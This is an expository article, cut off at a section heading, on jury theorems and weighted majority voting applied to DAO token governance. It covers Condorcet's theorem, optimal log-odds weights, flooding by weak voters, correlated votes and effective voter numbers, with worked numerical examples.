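# When more voters make group decisions worse: weak competence, correlated votes and large token holders

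## Votes on questions that have a right answer, and votes weighted by tokens

A jury theorem is a mathematical result about how likely a group is to vote for the correct answer, given the number of voters, what each one knows and how their votes count. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the first one in 1785. Scholars forgot it until Duncan Black rediscovered it in the 1950s, and it has since become the technical core of the argument that democracies make good decisions. Under Condorcet's assumptions, a large crowd of barely informed voters almost always chooses correctly between two answers. Under different assumptions, extra voters can make the group less accurate. This now matters in practice for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which run largely on blockchain code, have no central management and settle most questions by a vote of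 their members.

### Pooling information and pooling preferences

A vote can pool information or preferences, and DAOs hold votes of both kinds. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, studied 48 DAOs on the Ethereum blockchain and divided the DAOs' work into two tasks: maintaining the code and managing the money. Suppose a DAO that runs a lending service votes on whether a code upgrade is safe. The new code either has a flaw that would let a thief drain the deposits or it doesn't, regardless of the vote, so the members' votes are evidence about a fact. If the DAO instead votes on whether to spend a tenth of its treasury on community grants rather than developers' pay, two members who agree on every fact may still want different things, and the vote decides whose wishes prevail.

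This distinction affects whether more voters help. In a preference vote, bringing in someone who would have stayed away makes the tally more representative, however little they know. In an information vote, a newcomer contributes only evidence, which may be poor or may repeat what others have already supplied. Most formal work on voting since the economist Kenneth Arrow has dealt with preferences, as Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983) noted in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, which collected the scattered results on accuracy. Real proposals often involve both preferences and facts. The vote on grants may depend partly on whether last year's grants brought in any users.

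### Condorcet's theorem

A voter's *competence* is the probability that they would pick the correct one of two options when deciding alone. *Collective accuracy* is the probability that the vote as a whole picks it. Votes are *independent* when, given which option is correct, knowing whether one voter is right doesn't help predict whether another is. They are *correlated* when they tend to be right or wrong together, for example because the voters read the same article. Votes can be correlated even in a secret ballot, which stops people from copying each other's votes, because shared evidence still pushes them the same way, as Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*.

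Grofman and colleagues list five assumptions behind the theorem:

- There are exactly two options, and one of them is correct.
- Before anyone votes, each option is equally likely to be the correct one.
- A simple majority decides.
- Every voter has the same competence, *p*.
- The votes are independent.

For an odd number of voters *N*, with *m* = (*N* + 1)/2 votes making a majority, collective accuracy is then

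$$P_N = \sum_{h=m}^{N} \binom{N}{h} p^h (1-p)^{N-h}$$

This adds up the probabilities of all outcomes in which at least *m* voters are right. The theorem states that as voters join, collective accuracy rises towards 1 if *p* is above one half, falls towards 0 if *p* is below one half, and stays at one half if *p* is exactly one half.

Three voters with a competence of 0.731 show the arithmetic. All three are right with probability 0.731³, or about 0.391. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.731² × 0.269, or about 0.431. Together that makes 0.822, a gain of nine percentage points over one such voter deciding alone. The law professor Jeff Strnad (2025), in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, tabulated collective accuracy for small groups at several levels of competence:

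| Competence of each voter | 3 voters | 5 voters | 7 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.731 | 0.822 | 0.876 | 0.911 |
| 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.547 | 0.555 |
| 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.475 | 0.463 | 0.453 | 0.445 |
| 0.269 | 0.178 | 0.124 | 0.089 |

When seven voters are each barely better than a coin, their majority vote is also barely better than a coin. Making up for such weak competence takes many more voters. With 3,000 independent voters who are each right with probability 0.525, Strnad puts collective accuracy at about 0.997, well above that of seven much better-informed voters. By the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes approaches 52.5% as the electorate grows, and a majority needs only more than 50%.

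The same mechanism makes larger groups less accurate when each voter is right less than half the time. If each voter's competence falls from 0.525 to 0.475, a majority of 3,000 voters is right about three times in a thousand. Concern about this case is part of the philosopher Jason Brennan's criticism of majority voting in *Against Democracy* (2016).

Few specialists take literally the claim that a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dietrich and Spiekermann call the idea of an infallible crowd untenable and suggest treating any theorem that implies it as an argument against the theorem's premises. Misleading evidence can mislead a million people as easily as ten. They find the theorem's more modest claim, that larger groups do better, easier to defend, though it can also fail when voters differ in competence.

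### How token voting works

Members of a DAO hold governance tokens, which can be bought and sold and normally carry one vote each. Someone with 10,000 tokens then has 10,000 votes and can buy more. DAOs have experimented with other rules, but token-weighted voting remained the dominant method in the systems compared in *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026).

A proposal usually begins as a discussion in an online forum. Someone then submits it formally, which in many DAOs requires a minimum number of votes. Token holders vote, and the software checks the result against the majority rule and the quorum, the minimum number of votes for a valid result. Approved changes often wait for a set time before the software carries them out, and anyone can inspect them during the wait. This delay protects the DAO only if someone with the power to cancel the changes is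 watching.

In 36 of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues examined, token holders must register the wallet that contains their tokens before they can vote, and on average only 21% of outstanding tokens were registered. This is partly due to apathy and partly because many tokens are held by centralised exchanges, which mostly do not register to vote. On average, these exchanges held more than a tenth of outstanding tokens for their customers, much as brokers hold shares for small investors. Binance, the largest exchange, registered in the DAO of the trading service Uniswap in 2022, but a public outcry led it to withdraw.

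Holders who do not want to follow every proposal can delegate their votes, a practice that began as a remedy for participation fatigue, according to *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025). The delegate casts the votes, while the holders keep their tokens and any income from them. Under the usual terms, as Pahari and colleagues describe them, the holder can take the votes back at any time, a wallet normally has to assign all its votes to a single delegate, and the delegate cannot pass them on. A delegate can control many votes while owning few tokens, and so stand to lose little from a bad decision.

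Even with delegation, turnout is very low. Madhwal and colleagues collected data on 54 DAOs on 5 October 2026 and averaged up to 20 recent proposals for each. In the median DAO, the votes cast equaled 4.3% of the token supply, and the number of voting addresses equaled 3.2% of registered delegates. The first figure understates turnout somewhat, because the supply includes tokens that shouldn't vote: those the DAO itself holds and those that employees and investors have not yet fully earned. But Pahari and colleagues found that such tokens typically make up about a fifth of the total, so excluding them would raise the figure only to between 5% and 6%. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites earlier research that put average participation at 6.3% in DAOs, compared with 70% to 80% in traditional corporations.

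### Why small holders stay uninformed

Small holders have little to gain from studying a proposal, so these figures don't simply show laziness. Suppose that the right decision on a proposal would add $10 million to the total value of a DAO's tokens. A member who holds one token in every 100,000 stands to gain $100. If there is one chance in a thousand that this member's votes will decide the outcome, then studying the proposal and voting correctly is worth ten cents at most to the member. Nearly all the benefit would go to other people. Economists call it rational ignorance when people stay uninformed because learning more would take more effort than it is worth to them. By contrast, a holder of 40% of the tokens stands to gain $4 million and is far more likely to decide the result.

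Strnad also discusses investors who hold small amounts of many tokens. They have little time for any one project, and some also own its competitors' tokens, so they may lose on one holding what they gain on another. They can be both uninformed about a vote and indifferent to its outcome.

Token holders with a small stake have little incentive to vote or to learn about the question. A campaign that persuades them to vote, or an interface that lets them vote with one click, doesn't give them more incentive to learn. There is therefore no reason to assume that these new voters will know as much as those who were already voting. This matters because Condorcet's theorem depends on how likely voters are to be right.

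### Strnad's three dangers

Strnad applies the jury theorems to token voting, asking how often different ways of voting, abstaining and delegating lead a DAO to the correct one of two options. Strnad identifies three dangers in direct participation, which means people casting their own votes instead of abstaining or delegating. *Flooding* occurs when many voters of low competence join and their votes get more weight than would maximize collective accuracy. The *dependency danger* arises when many voters rely on one source, so that a single piece of evidence is counted as if it were hundreds. The *danger from whales* is that one large holder, or one delegate with a large holder's power, outweighs everyone else's independent information. This could plausibly happen, since the largest delegate controlled about 42% of delegated votes in the median DAO for which Madhwal and colleagues had the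 data.

Strnad acknowledges that the analysis rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that every decision has a correct answer and that all voters want the group to find it, which rules out thieves, saboteurs and people who merely want to get their way. It also assumes that every voter can accurately work out the probability of being right from what they know. For correlated votes, Strnad also assumes that all the information in the electorate breaks down into independent items, with each voter holding some of them.

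Nobody in this model therefore does worse than a coin toss, because a member who knew that their first inclination was right only 40% of the time would vote the other way and be right 60% of the time. Extra voters do harm in Strnad's model because they know a little and their votes count as if they knew more. Condorcet's result that adding voters makes a majority less accurate when each is more likely to be wrong than right plays no part in this.

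Strnad made the assumptions generous on purpose. A voting method that performs badly among honest people who know exactly how much they know is unlikely to perform well among real people. The paper's warnings are therefore more persuasive than its recommendations, since a method that succeeds under these conditions could still fail without them. But the same assumptions also weaken the warnings. Members who shared the aim and knew their own limits would have every reason to hold back some or all of their votes, and if they coordinated well there would be no flood. Flooding happens only if people cast all their votes anyway, perhaps because someone urged them to or because they cannot tell how their knowledge compares with everyone else's. How often people do this has to be learned from experiments and voting records, not from the theory.

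### Disputes about the right answer

The first assumption has drawn the most criticism from philosophers. Whether a piece of code contains a flaw is a matter of fact, but many decisions also depend on what is fair or worth having, and critics of jury theorems doubt that there are facts about those things for a vote to identify. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the theorems can use a standard that a society has settled on, rather than universal moral truths, provided that the standard exists before the vote and does not depend on the result. They think a badly defined question is a more common problem. For example, if half the voters in a presidential election are judging who would serve the public good and the other half are saying whom they like, there is no single standard for judging whether the result is correct.

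Strnad defines the right answer for an "economic DAO", one whose token price reflects the value of the whole project, as the choice that maximises that price. Values can affect the price too: if investors care about wide participation, a DAO that provides it will be worth more. Under this definition, a vote on treasury spending can be right or wrong, but the definition is a stipulation, and it favours people with money to invest. Someone who uses the lending service every day but owns no tokens affects the price only indirectly. Strnad acknowledges part of this problem, conceding that the price-maximising choice might be to exploit users as large internet platforms do.

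Even when a question clearly has a right answer, accuracy is only one way to judge a vote on it. Others are whether the people bound by the decision consented to the procedure, whether they had a fair say, and whether they have reason to accept a result they dislike. The philosopher David Estlund grants that some citizens judge better than others but still rejects rule by the competent. He argues that nobody can establish beyond reasonable doubt who the competent are, and that those left out could rightly object to being ruled by the rest. Other critics hold that excluding people is unfair even when their incompetence is certain, because everyone has a right to an equal opportunity for influence.

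These arguments concern citizens, and they fit DAOs awkwardly. One token, one vote already gives people unequal influence, so an appeal to equality is an objection to that rule before it is an objection to any particular way of excluding uninformed holders. It is easier to claim that holders consented, since they chose to buy tokens and can usually sell them, but that argument doesn't cover users without tokens. Many supporters of DAOs nevertheless value participation for its own sake, as part of a project to move ownership and control of online services from a few companies to the people who use them. They may accept some loss of accuracy in a vote about grants, but much less readily in a vote about whether the code that protects the treasury is safe.

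## Theory: how votes should be weighted, and when an added voter helps

Flooding means that weak voters' votes carry more weight than they should. When voters are independent, an exact formula gives the weight each vote should have, and the same reasoning shows when adding a voter makes the group more accurate. Voters who share sources need different weights, which the next section covers.

### The optimal weight

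Suppose the members of a DAO split over whether a code upgrade is safe. Call the members on one side *S* and those on the other side *T*. Either everyone in *S* is right and everyone in *T* is wrong, or the reverse. If neither answer was more likely before the vote, the group should back whichever of these is more probable, given its members' competence. Independent probabilities multiply, so the chance that *S* is right and *T* wrong is

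$$\prod_{i\in S} p_i \prod_{j\in T} (1-p_j)$$

and the chance of the reverse is

$$\prod_{j\in T} p_j \prod_{i\in S} (1-p_i)$$

Dividing both by the product of everyone's (1 − *p*) shows that *S* is more likely to be right exactly when

$$\prod_{i\in S} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i} > \prod_{j\in T} \frac{p_j}{1-p_j}$$

Logarithms turn these products into sums. If each voter has the weight *w* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds that the voter is right, then the side with the greater total weight is more likely to be right.

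No other rule is more accurate than this one. A voting rule names the winning side for every possible split of the voters, and its accuracy is the total probability of the cases in which the right side wins. Choosing the side more likely to be right in every split maximizes that total. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, published the result for groups whose members want the same thing but differ in ability, such as a firm's three department heads. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, brought it to a wider audience, using a proof that Lloyd Shapley had found in 1979.

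| Competence | Optimal weight |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 |

A voter who is right 90% of the time should get about eleven times the weight of one who is right 55% of the time, and a voter who does no better than a coin flip should get none. Someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so the group should count that vote for the other side. (In Strnad's model such a voter would already have switched.) The weight depends only on the voter's own competence, so it stays the same if the group doubles in size or fills with experts, although the voter's chance of deciding the outcome may change a great deal.

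Shapley and Grofman's main example is a group of five with competences 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. If one of the two best members decides alone, the group is right with probability 0.900. A simple majority of all five does worse, at 0.877, because the three weaker members can outvote the two stronger ones. With optimal weights accuracy is 0.927. The weighted rule follows the two experts when they agree and lets the other three break the tie when they don't:

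- Both experts are right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.
- The experts disagree with probability 0.18, and the majority of the other three is then right with probability 0.648, which adds 0.117.

People who are right only 60% of the time can improve on a person who is right 90% of the time if their votes count only when the experts' votes cancel out.

Different weights can produce the same decisions. Shapley and Grofman point out that in this group, giving each expert 26% of the total weight and each of the others 16% works exactly as well as giving them 47% and 2%, because the same combinations of voters can win. But a modest change in one person's competence can change the best rule completely. For three voters at 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the best rule is to let the third decide alone, since the other two voters' combined weight is less than the third's. If the first voter improves to 0.65,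 simple majority becomes the best rule, with an accuracy of 0.719.

The derivation assumed that both answers were equally likely beforehand. If they weren't, the prior odds count like one more member's vote. If nine in ten upgrades of a certain kind have turned out to be safe, for example, the group should start with a weight of 2.20 for "safe", and the members who suspect a flaw must outweigh both that and the members who disagree with them. The same adjustment works when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other, and for code that guards a treasury it would usually favour caution.

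### Newcomers whose votes carry the right weight

Under optimal weights, adding an independent voter with a competence of at least 0.5 never makes the group less accurate. The group could give the new voter a weight of zero and decide as before, and optimal weights must do at least as well as that.

The group's accuracy rises only if the newcomer can change some outcome. Strnad proves this by pairing up the possible splits of the vote. If the newcomer's weight is too small to turn a losing side into a winning one, their vote doesn't affect the decision. When the weight is large enough, the rule switches sides only if the newcomer's vote makes the other side more likely to be right, so each switch improves the group's accuracy.

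The gains can be very small. Take one voter who is right with probability 0.9, with a weight of 2.20, and add voters who are right with probability 0.6, with a weight of 0.41 each. The first five change nothing, because together they still weigh less than the expert. With a sixth, the added voters can overrule the expert if they are unanimous, which raises accuracy from 0.900 to 0.901. A group with the right weights loses no accuracy by admitting everyone, but it may gain almost none even after adding many voters, and voting takes people's time.

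### Newcomers whose votes count equally

Most groups don't weight votes by competence, and under one person, one vote a newcomer with an edge over a coin can still do damage. The standard analysis adds two newcomers at a time to a group with an odd number of members, which avoids ties. Two extra votes matter only if the old group was split by a single vote. They can rescue a decision that the group was about to get wrong by one vote, if both newcomers are right, and they can spoil one that it was about to get right by one vote, if both are wrong. Let *A* be the probability that the old group is wrong by one vote and *B* the probability that it is right by one vote. The change in accuracy is then

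$$\Delta = p_i p_j A - (1-p_i)(1-p_j) B$$

Feld and Grofman (1984), in *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members*, used an early form of this formula. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, in *Are Two Better than One?*, derived a simple guarantee from it: the newcomers help if their two optimal weights add up to more than the weight of the best existing member. That condition is sufficient but not always necessary. Strnad rearranged the formula into an exact test. The newcomers help if, and only if,

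$$w_i + w_j > \ln(B/A)$$

Three voters at 0.8 show how demanding this can be. Their majority is right with probability 0.896. They are wrong by one vote with probability 0.096 and right by one vote with probability 0.384, which is four times as likely. The newcomers' odds of being right, multiplied together, must therefore exceed 4. Two newcomers of equal competence need odds of better than 2 to 1 each, which means a competence above two thirds. (One part of Strnad's statement omits the logarithm, which would set the bar at a combined weight of 4 instead of 1.39 and wrongly count many helpful pairs as harmful.)

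| Two newcomers join three voters at 0.8 | Collective accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nobody joins | 0.896 |
| Both at 0.8 | 0.942 |
| Both at two thirds | 0.896 |
| Both at 0.6 | 0.869 |
| Both at 0.5 | 0.824 |

Newcomers can improve a group's accuracy even if they are weaker than every existing member. In Ben-Yashar and Nitzan's example, two people with competences of 0.6 and 0.65 join a group whose members all have a competence of 0.7. If the original group has three members, accuracy rises from 0.784 to 0.796, and there is some gain whatever the group's original size. A newcomer can also lower accuracy despite being better than the group's average. Feld and Grofman's example is a group of one coin-flipper and two people who are always right, so the majority is never wrong. Adding a fourth member with a competence of 0.9, above the group's average of 0.83, lowers accuracy to 0.975 if ties are settled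 by a coin toss. Feld and Grofman instead compare the newcomer's competence with the accuracy of the existing group's majority. If nobody's competence is below 0.5, a newcomer who exceeds that accuracy always helps.

That condition is hard to meet when a group is already accurate. A majority that is right 90% of the time is sure to gain from a single recruit only if the recruit is right more than 90% of the time, although many weaker recruits would also help.

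### Flooding with voters who are all better than a coin

Adding two weak voters to the three voters at 0.8 lowers the group's accuracy by a few percentage points, and adding many can remove nearly all of its advantage over a coin flip. With 10 coin-flippers added, accuracy is 0.701; with 100 it is 0.571, and with 1,000 it is 0.523. Even if the 1,000 newcomers are each right with probability 0.501, so that every voter is better than a coin flip, the majority is right with probability of only about 0.548.

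Strnad states that repeatedly adding independent voters who are each better than a coin can push a majority's accuracy as close to 0.5 as one likes. The proof has a gap because it shows that accuracy can always fall further, but not by how much. It supposes that accuracy has a floor above 0.5 and argues that a group at that floor must include at least one voter who is better than a coin, so adding two sufficiently weak voters would lower accuracy further, which contradicts the existence of the floor. But accuracy can approach a floor without ever reaching it. For example, it could fall from 0.7 to 0.65, then to 0.625, and keep falling forever without passing 0.6.

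The result is still true, and it has a short direct proof that starts with any odd group of *n* voters and adds 2*m* voters who each decide by a fair coin flip.

1. The old group can affect the outcome only if the newcomers are nearly tied, with neither side of them ahead by more than *n* − 1 votes. Otherwise the newcomers decide alone, and they are right half the time.
2. The newcomers' lead is an even number, so there are *n* possible values for it in that range. Each has a probability of at most 1/√(π*m*).
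3. Even if the group were right every time the newcomers were nearly tied, its accuracy would exceed one half by at most *n*/(2√(π*m*)). This shrinks to nothing as *m* grows, so for any small margin ε there is an *m* that brings accuracy below 0.5 + ε/2.
4. Now make every newcomer slightly better than a coin, by ε/(4*m*). Improving one voter's competence by some amount raises collective accuracy by no more than that amount, so improving all 2*m* of them adds at most ε/2. Accuracy is still below 0.5 + ε.

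This proof depends on the newcomers getting closer to coin-flipping as their number grows. Paroush (1998), in *Stay away from fair coins*, had shown why this matters with a different argument, by constructing an endless sequence of voters, all above 0.5, whose majority never becomes more accurate than the best of them. Suppose the first two voters are at 0.8 and 0.7, the third at about 0.567, the fourth at 0.534, the fifth at 0.517 and so on, with each weight from the fourth voter on half the one before. All the weights after the first add up to no more than the first voter's weight, so letting that voter decide alone is at least as good as a majority vote, and the majority is right at most 80% of the time however many people join.

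Paroush adds, without proof, that accuracy might even tend to one half in such a case, and in this example it does. The advantage over a coin flip shrinks so fast from one voter to the next that even an infinite electorate has an expected lead of only about 1.3 votes for the right answer. The random variation in the vote grows without limit, so it eventually far exceeds that lead.

Paroush concludes from this that democracies have reason to restrict who may vote, and suggests that such reasoning may explain why children cannot. This conclusion goes much further than the theorem, which shows only that a majority can fail if voters come arbitrarily close to coin-flipping. The theorem does not identify any real group of such voters, and it does not rule out giving their votes less weight instead of excluding them.

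### The reply: large electorates recover

The same mathematics supports a strong argument for wide participation. If average competence stays a fixed distance above 0.5, a simple majority becomes almost certain to be right as the electorate grows, even if many voters are no better than chance or are usually wrong. In *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989) proved this for every distribution of competence, so nobody needs to know which voters are competent.

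The reason is that the expected lead grows faster than the noise. Let the average edge, *e*, be average competence minus one half. Among *n* voters, the expected number of right votes exceeds half by *ne*, while the typical random deviation is at most half the square root of *n*. Chebyshev's inequality, a standard bound on how often a random quantity falls far from its mean, then limits the chance of a wrong decision to 1/(4*ne*²). With 10,000 voters whose average competence is 0.55, this bound is 1%, and the true chance is far smaller.

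Small groups can break the rule. Owen and colleagues describe a group of three with competences 1, 0.28 and 0.28. The average is 0.52, but the majority is right with probability only 0.48, because the member who is always right is outvoted whenever the other two are both wrong. And if the average is exactly 0.5, a large group's accuracy can be anywhere between about 0.39 and 0.61, depending on how competence is distributed. Both results require some voters who are worse than a coin flip. If there are none, Feld and Grofman prove that a majority is always at least as accurate as its average member. Flooding can then pull a group's accuracy towards one half only if it also pulls the average competence there.

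Suppose a single expert who is right with probability 0.9 is joined by voters who are each right with probability 0.55. Because every newcomer is better than chance by the same margin, the theorem guarantees that the majority's accuracy approaches 1 as the group grows, but it first falls well below the expert's 0.9.

| Newcomers at 0.55 | Accuracy with equal votes | Accuracy with optimal weights |
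|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.748 | 0.900 |
| 8 | 0.713 | 0.900 |
| 20 | 0.735 | 0.901 |
| 50 | 0.795 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 0.861 | 0.930 |
| 150 | 0.902 | 0.948 |
| 1,000 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

The exact test for two newcomers explains why accuracy falls at first and then recovers. An expert alone is nine times as likely to be right as wrong, so the first pair would need joint odds of more than 9 to help, and two voters at 0.55 have joint odds of only 1.49. This threshold falls as the group grows, because a narrow majority becomes less likely to be right. After six newcomers it is 1.52, still slightly too high for the next pair to help. After eight it is 1.45, and every pair from then on helps. With equal votes, it takes nearly 150 newcomers to recover the accuracy lost by adding the first eight.

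An expert panel that admits a handful of casual voters may thus be making a mistake that a national electorate wouldn't make. In a DAO, recruiting a few dozen voters could make decisions worse, while recruiting thousands of the same kind would make them better. This assumes that each person's vote counts equally, which token voting does not ensure.

How far the reply goes depends on whether the average stays constant as the group grows. *When is Condorcet's Jury Theorem valid?* (Berend and Paroush, 1998) shows that, except in electorates where nearly everyone is almost always right or almost always wrong, accuracy tends to 1 if and only if the average edge multiplied by the square root of the number of voters grows without limit. The edge may shrink as people join, so long as it shrinks more slowly than 1/√*n*. The flooding result is consistent with the theorem on averages because the flood's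 voters have an edge that shrinks faster than that.

The condition also implies that dividing voters' edge over 0.5 by ten multiplies the number of voters needed for a given accuracy by a hundred. For a majority of equally competent voters to be right 95% of the time takes about 270 voters if each is right with probability 0.55, about 6,800 at 0.51, and about 676,000 at 0.501.

Adding voters may lower their average competence. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, consider a committee with a fixed budget of study time, where each person's edge over chance grows in proportion to the time they spend. If one person with the whole budget would be right with probability 0.8, three people with a third of it each would be right with probability 0.6, and their majority with probability 0.648. To match the one person, the three would have to learn slightly more than twice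 as fast, perhaps by teaching each other. Token holders have no common budget of hours, but those with a smaller share of the votes have less incentive to study, which could lower their competence in a similar way.

Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, asks how likely the theorem's conclusion is if one has no evidence about whether competence leans above or below 0.5. Suppose that each voter's competence is drawn at random from a range centred on 0.5. The probability that a growing electorate becomes certain to be right is then zero, because the average edge is a chance deviation of about 1/√*n*, which is just too small to meet Berend and Paroush's condition. If the draws lean even slightly upwards, the conclusion holds with probability 1. The theorem therefore can't serve as evidence that voters are competent, and someone who invokes it has to show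 separately that competence leans the right way, although a modest share of informed voters would be enough under Strnad's assumption that nobody does worse than a coin.

### Estimating competence

Optimal weights would remove the dip, but calculating them requires knowing each voter's competence, which can be estimated from a track record. If a voter was right on *k* of *m* earlier questions, *k*/*m* estimates their competence, and the log-odds of that fraction estimate their optimal weight. But a voter who got three out of three right would then receive infinite weight and decide every vote.

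Berend and Kontorovich, in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, study what to do about this. They show that without any assumptions about competence, no rule based on track records is best in all cases. For short records they propose a cautious weight, the share of right answers minus one half, which stays finite but cannot take full advantage of a single outstanding expert. For long records the log-odds work well. Their third option assumes a prior distribution of competence, with parameters α and β, and uses the weight

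$$\ln\frac{\alpha + k}{\beta + m - k}$$

which is optimal if the prior is correct. When every level of competence is equally likely beforehand, α and β are both 1. Three right answers out of three then earn a weight of ln 4, the same as for a voter known to be at 0.8, and thirty out of thirty earn ln 31, or 3.4. A person with no record gets zero.

It takes a long record to tell apart the voters who matter most for flooding. Over 100 questions, a coin-flipper gets 55 or more right about 18% of the time, and a voter who is right 55% of the time on average gets 50 or fewer right about as often. Telling the two apart with reasonable confidence takes around 400 questions. Few DAO voters will have voted on that many proposals, and for many proposals nobody ever establishes which choice was correct.

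Rough weights may be good enough, though, if they put the voters in roughly the right order. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) models a "judge" who assigns weights to a panel, as a senior researcher does with the reviewers of a conference paper. The judge cannot see the panellists' competence, so they rate each one by how often the two of them would agree. In one example, the panel's competences are 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The optimal rule lets the best panellist decide alone, with an accuracy of 0.9, while equal votes give 0.82. A judge who is right only 60% of the time badly underestimates the best panellist but still ranks everyone correctly, and the resulting weights give 0.898, which is almost all of the possible gain over equal votes.

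If the same judge had a competence of 0.4, and so was usually wrong, they would mistake good panellists for bad ones, give all of them negative weights and reverse every decision, for an accuracy of 0.102. Abramowitz and colleagues ran simulations to see how much this risk matters. When everyone was more accurate than a coin flip and competences were spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, adding one judge to a panel of five raised accuracy from 0.897 to 0.936, and adding more judges did not raise it further. When some people could be less accurate than a coin flip and the judge had to be drawn from the panel, the result depended on how competence was distributed. With an even spread, plain majority voting usually did better.

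Equal voting relies on a crude estimate that everyone is equally competent, but it is sometimes close to optimal. *One person, one weight* (Baharad, Nitzan and Segal-Halevi, 2022), as cited by Abramowitz and colleagues, finds that this is true under certain distributions of competence above 0.5. *Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (Berend and Harmse, 1993) finds that, under its assumptions about how expertise is distributed, letting the best member decide alone is far more likely than simple majority to be the optimal rule, especially in large panels. These findings are compatible because a rule that is rarely optimal may still be nearly as accurate as the optimal one. Using the expert rule also requires knowing who the expert is.

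Romaniega Sancho suggests a compromise for cases in which equal votes would fail. Everyone gets a weight of at least 1, so nobody loses the vote or has it counted in reverse. Voters who score higher on an imperfect measure of competence get more weight, up to a cap. Large electorates then almost always reach the right answer, even from unfavourable starting points, if the measure is related to competence and the cap is high enough. This leaves the problem of choosing the measure and deciding who chooses it.

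Token voting weights votes by the number of tokens held. That number is probably related to competence, since large holders have more reason to study a proposal, but weighting votes in proportion to it gives large holders too much weight. If a small holder is right 55% of the time, a holder with a hundred times as many tokens would have to be wrong only about once in 500 million votes to deserve a hundred times the weight.

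## Theory: what happens when voters share sources

The weights in the previous section are optimal only if votes are independent. When voters rely on the same source, those weights can let them outvote someone who knows more.

### Three thousand followers of one post

Suppose 3,000 members of a DAO know nothing about a proposed upgrade, and all vote the way a popular Discord post recommends. The post is right with probability 0.525, so each of these members is too. Either all 3,000 are right or all are wrong, so their votes are perfectly correlated.

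Strnad explains the dependency danger by adding to this case a single expert who is right with probability 0.731. If all the voters were independent, the expert should get a weight of 1 and each member a weight of 0.1. The 3,000 members alone would then be right with probability 0.997, and the expert would add almost nothing. But if the members all follow the post, their votes together count as one piece of evidence with a weight of 0.1. The expert's weight is ten times that, so the expert should decide alone, and the group is then right with probability 0.731.

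If a rule still gives each follower a weight of 0.1, the followers have a combined weight of 300. They always outvote the expert, and accuracy falls to 0.525. Eleven followers are enough to outvote the expert, because their combined weight of 1.1 exceeds the expert's weight of 1. Ten would only tie. Under one person, one vote, two followers are enough.

The post can do damage even when only some of the 3,000 voters follow it. Suppose the rest decide independently with the same competence of 0.525, there is no expert, and all votes count equally.

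| Followers among 3,000 voters | Collective accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.997 |
| 100 | 0.90 |
| 200 | 0.59 |
| 300 | 0.53 |

With 300 followers, the 2,700 independent voters have an expected lead of only 135 votes for the right answer. When the post is wrong, its followers cast 300 votes for the wrong answer, which nearly always outweighs that lead. The whole electorate is therefore only about as accurate as the post, even though just one voter in ten follows it.

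Following a shared source can also help, if the source is good and the group is small. If three people are each right with probability 0.525, their majority is right with probability 0.537 when each decides alone, but 0.9 when all three follow a source that is right with probability 0.9. Adding more followers cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 0.9.

Few real voters follow a single post so closely, but many other things push votes the same way. Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy include shared concepts and methods, and even heat or noise that makes everyone in a room judge worse.

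### The effective number of voters

One way to measure the overlap is to ask how many independent voters would produce a vote share that varies as much as the group's does. Let each of *n* voters have competence *p*, and let *r* be the correlation between any two voters' being right. A single vote, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The variance of the share of right votes adds up *n* of these variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rp*(1 − *p*) each, and divides the total by *n*²:

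$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)r\bigr]$$

For independent voters the bracket equals 1. A correlated group therefore has the same spread as a smaller independent group of size

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

This is the effective number of voters. As *n* grows, it approaches but never exceeds 1/*r*. With a correlation of 0.1, a group of 10 has an effective number of 5.3, a group of 100 has 9.2, and a group of 1,000 has 9.9. No group with that correlation has a steadier vote share than ten independent voters. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) derives the formula as part of a general theory of combining unreliable problem-solvers, such as juries and collections of computer programs.

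The effective number describes the spread of the vote share, not accuracy. For example, voters in one large crowd might each be right with probability 0.95 on half of the questions and 0.55 on the other half. Voters in another large crowd might each be right with probability 0.85 on 80% of the questions and 0.35 on the remaining 20%. In both crowds, voters decide independently within each question.

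Both crowds have an average competence of 0.75, a correlation of 0.21 and an effective number of at most 4.7. But the first crowd's majority is almost always right, because each voter is better than a coin flip even on the harder questions. The second crowd's majority is right on only 80% of questions. On the other 20%, the typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right, so the majority of a large crowd is almost always wrong. Aksu proves that, in general, the majority of a very large crowd errs as often as circumstances push the typical voter's competence below one half. If correlation never pushes competence that low, the crowd needs more voters to reach the same accuracy, but its majority still becomes almost always right as it grows.

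### When a group of moderate size does best

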